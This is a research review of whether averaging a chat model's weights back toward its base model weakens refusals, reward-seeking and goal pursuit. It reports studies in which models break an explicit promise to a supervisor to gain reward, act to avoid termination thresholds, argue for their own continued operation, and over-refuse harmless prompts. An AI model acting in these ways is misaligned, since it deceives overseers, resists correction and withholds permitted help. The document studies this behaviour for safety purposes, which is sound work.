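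The experiment compares stages of post-training but does not test the base model. It keeps model size, pretraining, prompts and test items the same, but capability still changes during reinforcement learning. The paper also suggests that staying close to a reference model may have limited power-seeking. This is hard to reconcile with Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference.

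A larger production run shows a different trend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. It examines whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its attempts. If the grader rewards exactly what users and developers want, behaviour alone can't reveal which of the three a model follows.

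In one experiment, two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership have conflicting preferences. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while leadership wants honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

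Højmark and colleagues also used neutral questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 evaluations at four checkpoints. Over training, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other. A general improvement at absorbing documents should have affected every pairing, so it probably doesn't explain the trend. The trend was strong on short programming problems but weak or mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations.

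The behaviour in the o3 experiment is closer to what worries supporters of dilution, because the late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to get a reward. The experiment also controls for size and pretraining. But the earliest checkpoint had already had some reinforcement learning, so the starting level is unknown. Greater capability may still contribute to the trend, although Højmark and colleagues found none of the alternative explanations they examined adequate.

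The two results can both be right. InstrumentalEval mostly scores what a model writes about an imagined situation, while the o3 experiment measures whether o3's actions change with its beliefs about the grader. A model that suspects it is being tested might write a reassuring answer because it expects graders to reward one, so its InstrumentalEval score could fall while its reward-seeking rises.

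Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at long tasks without making it pursue anything unwanted. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares a coding agent's behaviour on 100 programming tasks, each run three times, before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the agent explored more, and phrases in which it corrected itself rose from 0.63 to 1.14 per attempt. The paper describes this as legitimate exploration, not reward hacking. Moving the weights back toward the base model would probably weaken these useful habits too.

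Evidence about self-preservation is harder to connect to reinforcement learning. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a released Anthropic model, often went back to fix failed tasks when its pass rate was below a threshold for termination. It openly said that the threshold was its reason, and it never concealed its actions or gave itself more access. There is no earlier checkpoint for comparison, so any stage of training could be responsible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two other experiments and calls the evidence for self-preservation consistent but weak. In one, the model could keep its goal only by taking a harmful action, so it may just have been solving the problem it was given.

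Supervised fine-tuning can also teach self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, the model acted as a university help-desk assistant. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it running during an account migration. The experimenters taught this behaviour deliberately, so ordinary fine-tuning may not produce it. But it can arise without reinforcement learning, so removing only the weight changes from reinforcement learning would leave a tendency like this in place.

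| Source | Models compared | What stays the same | Main obstacle to blaming reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alparslan and colleagues | Olmo 3 after successive stages | size, pretraining, prompts | changing capability; unreliable judges |
| Højmark and colleagues | o3 early and late in one run | size, pretraining, test tasks | changing capability; no checkpoint from before the run |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | one coding agent before and after | starting model, test tasks | measures work habits, not unwanted goals |
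| *SysAdmin* | released models | test environment | no comparison across training stages |

### Safety taught by reinforcement learning

Olmo 3 had largely learned to refuse before its reinforcement learning began, but some developers use that stage to teach refusal directly.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained two "teacher" models from the same checkpoint, one for coding and other long tasks and one for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. It then combined the two through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate its teachers.

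The second teacher first learned refusal from supervised examples. Another model wrote reasoning and answers with Reflection's safety policy in its prompt, and a judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The teacher then trained on the remaining answers without seeing the policy, so it had to reason about safety on its own. These examples made up 1.6% of its supervised data. In reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a 5% weight, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. The reward favoured refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

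Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the supervised model but reduced compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, Beam ended with about 3.5% more refusals of harmful requests than the supervised model and about 1.6% less compliance with harmless ones. Most of the refusal behaviour was therefore present after supervised fine-tuning, and much of the effect of reinforcement learning was to make the teacher more cautious in general.

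*Beyond SFT* (2025) argues that supervised training alone doesn't make reasoning models robustly safe, because the safety gains vary a lot between models and datasets and the training often reduces reasoning ability. It finds that reinforcement learning balances safety and reasoning ability better. Returning a model trained this way to its supervised checkpoint would remove some safety along with any agency that reinforcement learning had added.

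Reflection AI also offers a rule for predicting what reinforcement learning will do to a behaviour. Let π be the share of responses that show the behaviour, and let g be how much better those responses score than the alternatives, in standard deviations. The log-odds L of the behaviour, which is the logarithm of π / (1 − π), then changes at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Reinforcement learning amplifies the behaviour if g is positive and suppresses it if g is negative. The behaviour's frequency matters as much as its reward. The product π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half of the responses show the behaviour but about 0.01 when 1% do, so the log-odds of the rare behaviour grow about 25 times more slowly. A behaviour that never occurs doesn't grow at all.

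After fitting the constant on one run, Reflection used a related equation to predict reward gains in 318 runs. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler estimate based on the best of several attempts. The rule describes one developer's recipe and may not carry over to others.

Reflection trained a model to admit when it didn't know an answer. The model rarely did this at first, so reinforcement learning had little to reward. Reflection therefore began by adding supervised examples, two thirds of which had such admissions as answers. Reinforcement learning then made the behaviour more consistent. At the start of that stage, when the model reasoned at length, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the questions it declined when reasoning briefly. By the end, this figure was 12%.

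The same rule may apply to agency. If a model occasionally games a test after supervised training and the reward favours doing so, reinforcement learning would make the behaviour more common. Undoing the reinforcement learning would then reduce the behaviour to its earlier rate, not eliminate it.

### Refusal in models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and reinforcement learning often lengthens it. If a model's refusals depend on that reasoning, changing how the model reasons could disrupt them, even if the change had nothing to do with safety.

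In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested how much a model's chain of thought determines whether it refuses, using four open models and 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers to the same prompt often varied, but much less when they followed the same chain of thought. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose safety training included reinforcement learning, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

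On some prompts, the chain of thought clearly determined whether the model refused or complied. In a Llama model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence was often enough to determine this. For a request about identity theft, an opening that described someone asking the model for help always led to refusal, while an opening in which the model started working out how someone might do it led to nearly full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of thought determined the outcome more gradually.

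Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a model will refuse can mostly be predicted before its reasoning starts. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal from the activations at the first token of the chain of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across four models, including Olmo 3 7B Think and GPT-OSS-20B. The first token itself predicted very little, so the information was in the activations.

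Turning reasoning on, compared with leaving it off, changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Olmo 3 and two other models became more compliant in general, while GPT-OSS-20B became less compliant.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a classifier can predict most outcomes correctly and still miss the borderline cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected such cases to study how the decision forms. Both groups found that the beginning of the reasoning matters most. Ri and colleagues report that after the first 20% of the reasoning, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes.

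For clearly harmful requests, refusal may depend mainly on how a model processes the prompt, and it might survive the loss of some reasoning skill. Borderline requests are riskier, because a small change in weights could change the first sentence of the answer and therefore the rest of it. The experiments don't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show which training stage produced the early decision.

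### What post-training creates and what it makes reliable

In the models tested so far, the base model already refuses some harmful requests. Post-training mainly makes refusal more reliable, as in the rise from 48% to 90% on JailbreakBench. That reliability is most of what makes refusal useful, because if a model refuses only half of all harmful requests, a determined user can rephrase a request until it works. If moving the weights back toward the base model removes the reliability that post-training added, refusal can therefore be useless as a safeguard even when the base model has a well-established disposition to refuse.

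Other safety dispositions depend more on post-training. Beam rarely admitted ignorance until it was trained on supervised examples of doing so, so this kind of honesty might fade before refusal does as the weights move back. A developer's own rules about which sensitive requests to answer could also fade earlier, since there is no particular reason for a base model to follow them.

Reward-seeking is the best candidate for a form of agency that reinforcement learning creates or greatly strengthens. A base model has never been trained against a grader, so a large shortfall b is plausible. In that case, moving the weights back toward the base model would remove reward-seeking early. Instrumental reasoning seems a weaker candidate, because in Olmo 3 it was already present after supervised fine-tuning and later reinforcement learning reduced it. Moving the weights back could therefore weaken reward-seeking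 while strengthening instrumental reasoning. None of these experiments measured refusal and agency together in the same base model and its post-trained version.

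## Measurements on the line between chat model and base model

Several groups have averaged a chat model with its base model and tested the mixtures at regular steps of α. Most of them wanted to recover abilities that post-training had damaged, so they tested accuracy and instruction following much more thoroughly than safety. One group counted refusals along the line, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of agency there.

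### A sweep to reduce overconfidence

The most detailed sweep is in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, in which Hu, Minixhofer and Collier tried to undo the overconfidence that post-training causes. They grouped a model's answers by how confident the model was and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error is 0 if accuracy matches confidence at every level, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

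On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 base model had a calibration error of 0.02, and its chat version had an error of 0.53. Accuracy fell only from 42.4% to 39.8%, so the chat model was far more confident without being right more often. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, post-training raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

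Hu and colleagues mixed eight pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. They mixed each pair at every α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They mainly used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights. They compared it with straight-line averaging and with DARE-TIES, which drops some of the weight changes before adding the rest to the base. Accuracy differed little between the methods. At α = 0.5, for example, Gemma-3 12B scored 44.1% on MMLU-Pro with SLERP, 44.0% with straight-line averaging and 43.3% with DARE-TIES.

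Diluting the chat model with the base model's weights had the intended effects. At α = 0.5, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 49.4% for the base model and 47.8% for the chat model. Its calibration error was 0.22, compared with 0.48 for the chat model. Some mixtures also gave more varied answers to open-ended prompts without becoming less useful, and one predicted how groups of people would respond in surveys and experiments better than either its base or its chat model.

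The paper suggests α = 0.5 as a default that works well across benchmarks, but that value suits knowledge tests better than tests of what post-training teaches. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning a term three times. At α = 0.5, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's IFEval score fell from 80.6 to 51.9, a loss of nearly half of what post-training had added. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, fell from 63.1% to 52.6%.

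Hu and colleagues also tried coefficients above 1, which matter for any plan to make up for lost refusals by enlarging the safety stage. Gemma-3 12B's IFEval score fell from 75.4 at α = 1.1 to 50.5 at 1.6 and 10.3 at 2, and its MATH accuracy fell from 55.1% at 1.1 to 0.6% at 2. These coefficients enlarged the whole post-training delta. Enlarging only a safety stage might do less damage, but a developer couldn't assume it would be harmless.

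### Safety scores at each coefficient

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging with a base model might weaken refusals, so they also tested Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on ToxiGen and WMDP. ToxiGen is a test about hateful statements, and a higher score is better. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out attacks, and Hu and colleagues treat a lower score as safer. The table also gives the IFEval scores of the SLERP mixtures for comparison.

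| α | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Gemma IFEval | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP | Qwen IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 71.4 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 29.4 |

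Reducing α from 1 to 0.9 lowered Gemma's ToxiGen score by 28.2 points, 65% of the gap between the chat model and the base model. The same step lowered its IFEval score by only 0.9 points, under 2% of the gap, and its accuracy on hard MATH problems from 55.8% to 55.1%. If ToxiGen measured refusal and IFEval measured agency, this would be the unfavourable case of separation by dose, in which the model loses its refusals long before it stops pursuing goals.

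Gemma's steady IFEval score is not typical, though. The first tenth of dilution removed 5% of the IFEval gap in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, 19% in the 4-billion-parameter one, 35% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 52% in Llama-3.1 8B, whose score dropped from 73.0 to 39.2. In the Qwen and Llama models, slight dilution damaged instruction following as well, so even on the most generous reading of the tests, the contrast between safety and instruction following holds mainly for the larger Gemma models.

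### What the three tests measure

*ToxiGen* (2022) introduced a large collection of machine-generated statements for training and testing hate speech detectors. Almost all the statements are implicit, so a detector can't rely on slurs. Human annotators answered questions about each statement in a smaller test set, including whether it would be harmful if an AI system had written it.

Researchers use these statements in two ways, and *Eureka* (2024) reports both. In the discriminative version, the model labels each statement as toxic or neutral, and its score is the share of correct labels. In the generative version, the model receives several statements and continues the list, and GPT-4 rates how toxic the continuation is.

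Hu and colleagues describe their test as one of generative toxicity, but they probably ran the labelling version. They used the LM Evaluation Harness, a program for running benchmarks, and reported a single percentage. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) describes ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test of whether a model can identify hateful statements, scored by accuracy. Gemma's results also suggest labelling. Its score was 43.2 at every coefficient from 0 to 0.3, then 43.3 at 0.4 and 0.5. Six different models are unlikely to write equally toxic text to within a tenth of a point. They could easily get the same score if each gave the same label to nearly every statement and that label was right for about 43% of them.

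If so, the base model scores low because it can't sort hateful statements from harmless ones when asked, or because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request to do so. The low score doesn't mean that it writes hateful text. Qwen's base score of 60.3 is not far above the 50% that random guessing would give on a two-label test.

An overall score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. *Eureka* found that some models were often more than 40 points less accurate on toxic statements than on neutral ones. A mixture that labels every statement hateful and one that labels none hateful could both score close to 50%, but they would probably respond very differently to a harmful request.

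The ToxiGen results are still somewhat relevant to refusal, because a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can decline for that reason. But a model could mislabel statements in a multiple-choice format and still refuse to write a racist leaflet, or it could label every statement correctly and still write the leaflet.

WMDP is less relevant to refusal. It measures whether a model can correctly answer questions on hazardous subjects, and a chat model can score well on it but still refuse to give users the same answers. Gemma's base model scored 56.2 and its chat model 56.4. Because these scores are almost the same, WMDP can't detect the loss of safety training between the two models, and its nearly flat scores are not evidence that refusals survived.

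IFEval is an equally poor measure of agency, since a model that resists shutdown might still obey a word limit. The table therefore has no measure of agency, which dilution is supposed to remove, and at best an indirect measure of the effects of safety training, which dilution is supposed to preserve.

### The size of the first step

Much of the change in these results happens between α = 1 and α = 0.9. ToxiGen scores fell by 28.2 points in Gemma and 24.7 in Qwen over that step, but by only 0.1 points in each over the next step. Tests unrelated to safety show a similar pattern. Llama-3.1 8B's calibration error on GPQA dropped from 0.320 to 0.080 at α = 0.9, then to 0.071 at 0.8. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on hard MATH problems dropped from 49.0% to 35.8%, then to 35.5%.

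A real threshold could lie close to the chat model. Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning leaves the weights in a "sharp" minimum, where error rises steeply on either side, while the base model lies in a broader one. If so, a small step from the chat model toward the base model could change behaviour a great deal.

The jump could also come from how the prompts were formatted. Chat models work best when the prompt has markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. If the released chat models were tested with these markers and the mixtures weren't, many scores would jump between 1 and 0.9 even if the mixtures' behaviour changed smoothly. The paper describes its prompting only as the standard configuration of a public leaderboard.

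The IFEval scores of the Qwen mixtures suggest that something other than the weights varied. With straight-line averaging, Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.1 at α = 0.5, 32.7 at 0.6, 36.4 at 0.8 and 56.9 at 0.9. With SLERP, it scored 58.0 at 0.8, nearly 22 points higher than with straight-line averaging. At that coefficient, the two mixtures had almost the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro (45.5% and 45.7%) and on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks (55.4% and 55.1%). Models so alike on other tests shouldn't differ so much in following simple instructions. A change of prompt format between runs would explain the gap, but so might a fault in how some mixtures stop writing.

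The 65% loss on ToxiGen is therefore a reason to investigate small amounts of dilution, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the loss they cause. Anyone could repeat the test, since the weights are public. A repeat would need to use the same prompt format for every model and much smaller steps between 0.9 and 1.

### Whether a mixture can be less safe than the base model

Every mixture that Hu and colleagues tested scored worse than its base model on ToxiGen, WMDP or both, which contradicts their conclusion that no mixture was less safe than the base model. All nine Qwen mixtures scored worse on ToxiGen, and the six from α = 0.4 to 0.9 also scored worse on WMDP. All nine Gemma mixtures scored worse on WMDP.

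The differences are small, at most 2.6 points, and some may be noise. The rise on WMDP could also reflect better general recall rather than lost safety training, because the same mixtures answered more general-knowledge questions correctly. Gemma-3 12B at α = 0.5 scored 1.7 points above its base model on MMLU-Pro and 2.6 points above it on WMDP. A procedure that helps a model recall what it learned in pretraining will probably help it recall hazardous facts too.

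They also argue from principle that the base model is a "safety floor". Because anyone can already download it, they say, a mixture of the base model and the chat model is at least as safe as the base model and adds no new risk. The claim about new risk is reasonable for open models, because anyone with both sets of weights can average them. But it doesn't follow that every mixture is at least as safe as the base model.

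A base model is hard to direct, which limits its usefulness for misuse. Gemma's base model scored 19.4 on IFEval and solved 16.3% of the hard MATH problems, while the mixture at α = 0.9 scored 76.2 and solved 55.1%. If that mixture had also lost its refusals, it would be much more useful to someone planning harm than the base model, even though the base model refuses less than the chat model. Comparing the mixture with the base model also sets a low standard for a company that runs a chat service. Its users would otherwise get the chat model, so the mixture should match the chat model.

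### A sweep that counted refusals

Peng and colleagues measured refusal along the line from the LLaMA2 7B base model to its chat version. They reported the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, and they identified refusals by searching the responses for set phrases. They tested the models with both the base model's and the chat model's prompt formats, so that they wouldn't mistake an effect of the format for a change in safety.

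The attack success rate was much lower for the chat model than for the base model. With the chat model's format, mixtures close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model. This favors dilution because it means refusals can survive at least a small step toward the base model. In the ToxiGen results, by contrast, most of the loss came in the first tenth.

Both results may be correct, since they concern different models and different skills. A model can lose much of its refusal margin before its refusal rate changes, so a steady refusal rate near the chat model doesn't guarantee that the rate will hold closer to the base model. LLaMA2 came out in 2023, before outcome-based reinforcement learning became a usual stage of post-training, so its post-training delta lacks the component that most worries supporters of dilution.

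Counting refusals by matching set phrases was unreliable at the base model's end of the line. When the base model received the chat format, it sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, which contained phrases on the list, so these responses were wrongly counted as refusals. A mixture at a low α might do the same. The count is therefore most reliable near the chat model, where responses are fluent and refusals are explicit. Nearer the base model, someone has to read the responses or use a judge model.

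Safety basins have sharp edges, which Bach and colleagues compare to a step function, so the edge's position on this line would matter a great deal. The VISAGE score, which Peng and colleagues introduced to measure a basin's size, doesn't locate that edge. Bach and colleagues calculated the score by averaging how much safety remained along 100 random directions, so a chat model could score high and still lose its refusals quickly as its weights move toward the base model's.

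Safety can change gradually between two models. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) moved the weights from a model with supervised safety fine-tuning to one trained with unlearning, a stronger method. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, decreased slowly, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. A sudden drop in safety is more plausible on the way to a base model, because the mixtures lose their safety training, whereas both models in this experiment had it.

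### Averaging away preference training

The earlier sweep by Lin and colleagues diluted only the later preference training, because the model at α = 0 had already learned from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. The sweep is sometimes cited, including by Hu and colleagues, as a case of averaging with a base model.

That stage damaged other abilities unevenly. Translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues also tried mixing pretraining text into the preference training to prevent forgetting. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, this did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks.

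In this experiment, averaging lowered the score from a reward model that rated helpfulness and harmlessness together. A lower score could mean that the averaged model gave less useful answers, complied with more harmful requests, or both. The trade-off curve therefore can't show whether refusals faded faster than other behaviour, even though averaging diluted the stage that contained the harmlessness training.

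Lin and colleagues explain why averaging works with a simplified model of a classifier. Suppose two networks each rely on a different set of features, and each feature fails with some probability. If the two tasks are similar, the averaged network can use both sets, so it is less likely to make an error when a few features fail. If the tasks have nothing in common, the extra features help less. This explanation fits abilities that both networks have to some degree, but it doesn't predict what happens to a disposition that only one of them has, such as a trained refusal or a habit of reward-seeking.

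They expected different tasks to share more features in the layers nearest the input, because representing words well helps with almost every task. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. They then gave each part of the network its own coefficient. In their three-part illustration, the layers nearest the input keep 30% of the change from preference training, the middle layers 50% and the layers nearest the output 70%. Their method searches for the coefficients that give the highest reward while holding the overall amount of averaging fixed. It gave a better trade-off than a single coefficient, and the improvement also appeared in the larger Mistral 7B.

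If dilution used separate coefficients for different layers, a developer could search for a combination that lowers some measure of agency while keeping refusals above a set level. This would work only if agency and refusal depend on the layers in different ways, and if the measure of agency were good enough to guide the search. Lin and colleagues had an easier problem because they had a single reward to maximise.

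WARP, the longer procedure by Ramé and colleagues, is limited as evidence in the same way, because it also moves a model back toward a supervised checkpoint rather than the base model. Neither experiment tested how the model responds to harmful requests at each coefficient, and neither tested goal-directed behaviour.

### Reasoning appears in stages

Without a sweep that measures agency, the best available stand-in is long reasoning before an answer, which reinforcement learning often strengthens. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of the "instruct" and "thinking" versions of Qwen3 4B to get a model that reasons well but writes less. Both versions are post-trained, and the instruct version answers directly.

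They counted how many responses contained the marker that ends a block of reasoning. They also had each mixture attempt problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 64 times each, and recorded its average accuracy and the share of problems it solved at least once.

| Thinking model's share | AIME responses with the marker | Average AIME accuracy | AIME problems solved at least once | IFEval accuracy |
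|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.6% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 52.2% | 86.7% | 79.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.4% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.5 | 59.6% | 62.5% | 90.0% | 68.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80.5% | 93.3% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 86.6% |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. Up to a share of 0.4, almost no responses contained the marker, but the average answer to IFEval prompts grew from 1,174 tokens to 6,492. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker spread from almost no responses to almost all of them, and average accuracy rose by 15 points. Beyond 0.6, responses to the mathematics problems became longer again, but accuracy did not improve further between 0.8 and 1.

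The sudden change happened at different places in different models. It fell between 0.5 and 0.8 in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 pair, and between 0.4 and 0.8 when the researchers averaged Llama-3.1 8B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. A developer therefore couldn't measure the threshold in a small model and rely on it in a larger one.

The marker also made the change look more abrupt than it was. In one example, the mixture with a share of 0.4 wrote a full paragraph of deliberation about a simple question but closed it with the marker for calling a tool, so it would be counted as a response without reasoning. Lists of refusal phrases have a similar weakness. A detector that looks for the usual form of a disposition will miss it if it fades into an unusual form.

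IFEval accuracy fell to 68.8% in the middle of the line, compared with 83.5% for the instruct model and 86.6% for the thinking model. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that limit the length of the answer, since the mixtures had begun to deliberate without separating their reasoning from the answer. This result is a counterexample to the safety-floor argument's assumption that a mixture's behaviour always lies between that of the two models in it.

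Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the network were responsible for the reasoning habit by applying the 0.8 mixture to some of the 36 layers and leaving the instruct model's weights in the rest. With only the first third of the layers mixed, no response to the mathematics problems contained the marker. With only the last third mixed, 31% did, and with the last two thirds mixed, all of them did. They also separately tested each layer's attention components, which move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward components, which process the information at each position. When the feed-forward components kept the instruct model's weights, under 1% of responses contained the marker. When the attention components did, 99.9% of responses contained it, but accuracy fell from 80.5% to 71.5%. Mixing can therefore affect the habit of reasoning and the skill to reason correctly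 differently, which gives some support to using separate coefficients for different parts of a network.

In one test, the researchers moved the thinking model toward its pretrained base by replacing the instruct model in the 0.8 mixture with Qwen3 4B's base model. The result kept 80% of the thinking model's post-training delta. It still reasoned before every answer to the mathematics problems, and its IFEval accuracy was 85.0%, close to the thinking model's 86.6%. Average accuracy on AIME fell from 80.4% to 67.7%, although the mixture still solved 93.3% of the problems at least once. Mixing in the same share of the instruct model had not lowered accuracy. By the researchers' measure of weight difference, the base model is more than twice as far from the thinking model as the instruct model is, so the same share changes the weights more.

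After its weights were diluted by a fifth (α = 0.8), the reasoning model thus still reasoned at length, but its results were less reliable. If a tendency to pursue goals faded in the same way, a model at α = 0.8 would pursue its goals as often as before but reach them less often. In Gemma and Qwen, the ToxiGen scores had already lost most or all of their gains from post-training by that point, though it is unclear how well those scores measure safety. Wu and colleagues didn't test their diluted reasoning model on harmful requests, so it is unknown whether it still refused them.

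## What happens to safety when fine-tuned models are merged

Developers often merge two fine-tuned models to combine their skills, for example in coding and medicine. If models A and B both started from weights W, their plain average is

average = W + ½ × (A − W) + ½ × (B − W)

Averaging the weights of two models, A and B, fine-tuned from the same base model keeps half of the changes from A's training, as diluting A halfway back to the base would. But it also adds half of B's changes. A merge can therefore weaken A's refusals either by shrinking the weight changes that produce them or by adding changes that counteract them. Dilution only shrinks A's changes, so a merging experiment is informative about dilution only if its results come from that shrinking.

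### One unsafe model among safe ones

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that several popular merging methods could produce an unsafe model when used to combine a misaligned model with aligned ones. To prevent this, they used synthetic safety data when choosing the proportions of the merge, so that the choice favoured safety as well as skill.

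Later work sometimes overstates this finding. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) says that merges can be highly misaligned "even when each component model is individually safe", but the same passage attributes the problem to a single misaligned expert. The 2024 result shows the risk of merging in an unsafe model, but it doesn't establish that two models that both refuse well lose their refusals when merged.

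Roy and colleagues also ran merges of their own. With LLaMA-3 8B, they combined an instruction-tuned model, a version with extra safety training, and two specialised experts. The safety-trained version produced toxic output 6.1% of the time, compared with 25.8% and 24.1% for the two experts. A plain average of the models did so 22.7% of the time, close to the experts' rates and worse than the instruction-tuned model's 18.4%. When they read the responses to jailbreak prompts, they found that ordinary merges tended to behave like the most permissive expert.

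A method called AlignMerge chooses the merged weights by minimising the sum of three terms. The first is the distance from the component models. The second penalises movement away from the instruction-tuned model in directions that matter for safety. The method identifies these directions by measuring how strongly small weight changes affect the model's probabilities on safety prompts. The third term applies only when an alignment score falls below a floor, such as 95% of the instruction-tuned model's score. AlignMerge lowered the toxicity rate to 8.3% and scored the same as the plain average on instruction following. Without the second term, the toxicity rate was 14.7%, and without the third, it was 13.9%.

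These numbers need independent confirmation. Roy and colleagues report that the plain average had moved 0.31 in the safety-relevant directions, although none of the component models had moved more than 0.27. An average can't be farther from the starting point than its farthest component, so either the figure is wrong or it measures something other than what they describe. The general pattern is still plausible, and if a base model acts like a permissive expert, it suggests that moving a model's weights back toward the base would weaken safety.

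### Refusal without judgement

Merging can also preserve some parts of safety training better than others. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They trained one on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade how harmful a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 3. They trained the other on WildJailbreak, a large set of adversarial prompts, to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal shares using four standard methods.

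| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Straight-line average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merges kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all of the ability to tell how dangerous a request is. The DARE-TIES merge refused the most jailbreaks, but it also refused 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original chat model. A sweep of α that counts only refusals could be misleading in the same way, because a diluted model that has lost this ability could still refuse most dangerous requests while also refusing many harmless ones.

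Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the weight changes. The refusal model was trained on almost 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000. In every layer, the refusal model's weight change was four to five times larger than the grading model's. The two changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't point in opposite directions overall.

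The size of the weight changes matters most directly in TIES, which discards the smallest ones. Where the two models changed a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the direction with the larger total change. It kept the refusal model's direction in 73.5% of these conflicts. DARE-TIES deletes changes at random, then resolves conflicts the same way. SLERP gave almost the same result as the straight-line average because fine-tuning had barely changed the direction of the weights, and the merging software switches to a straight line when two models are that similar.

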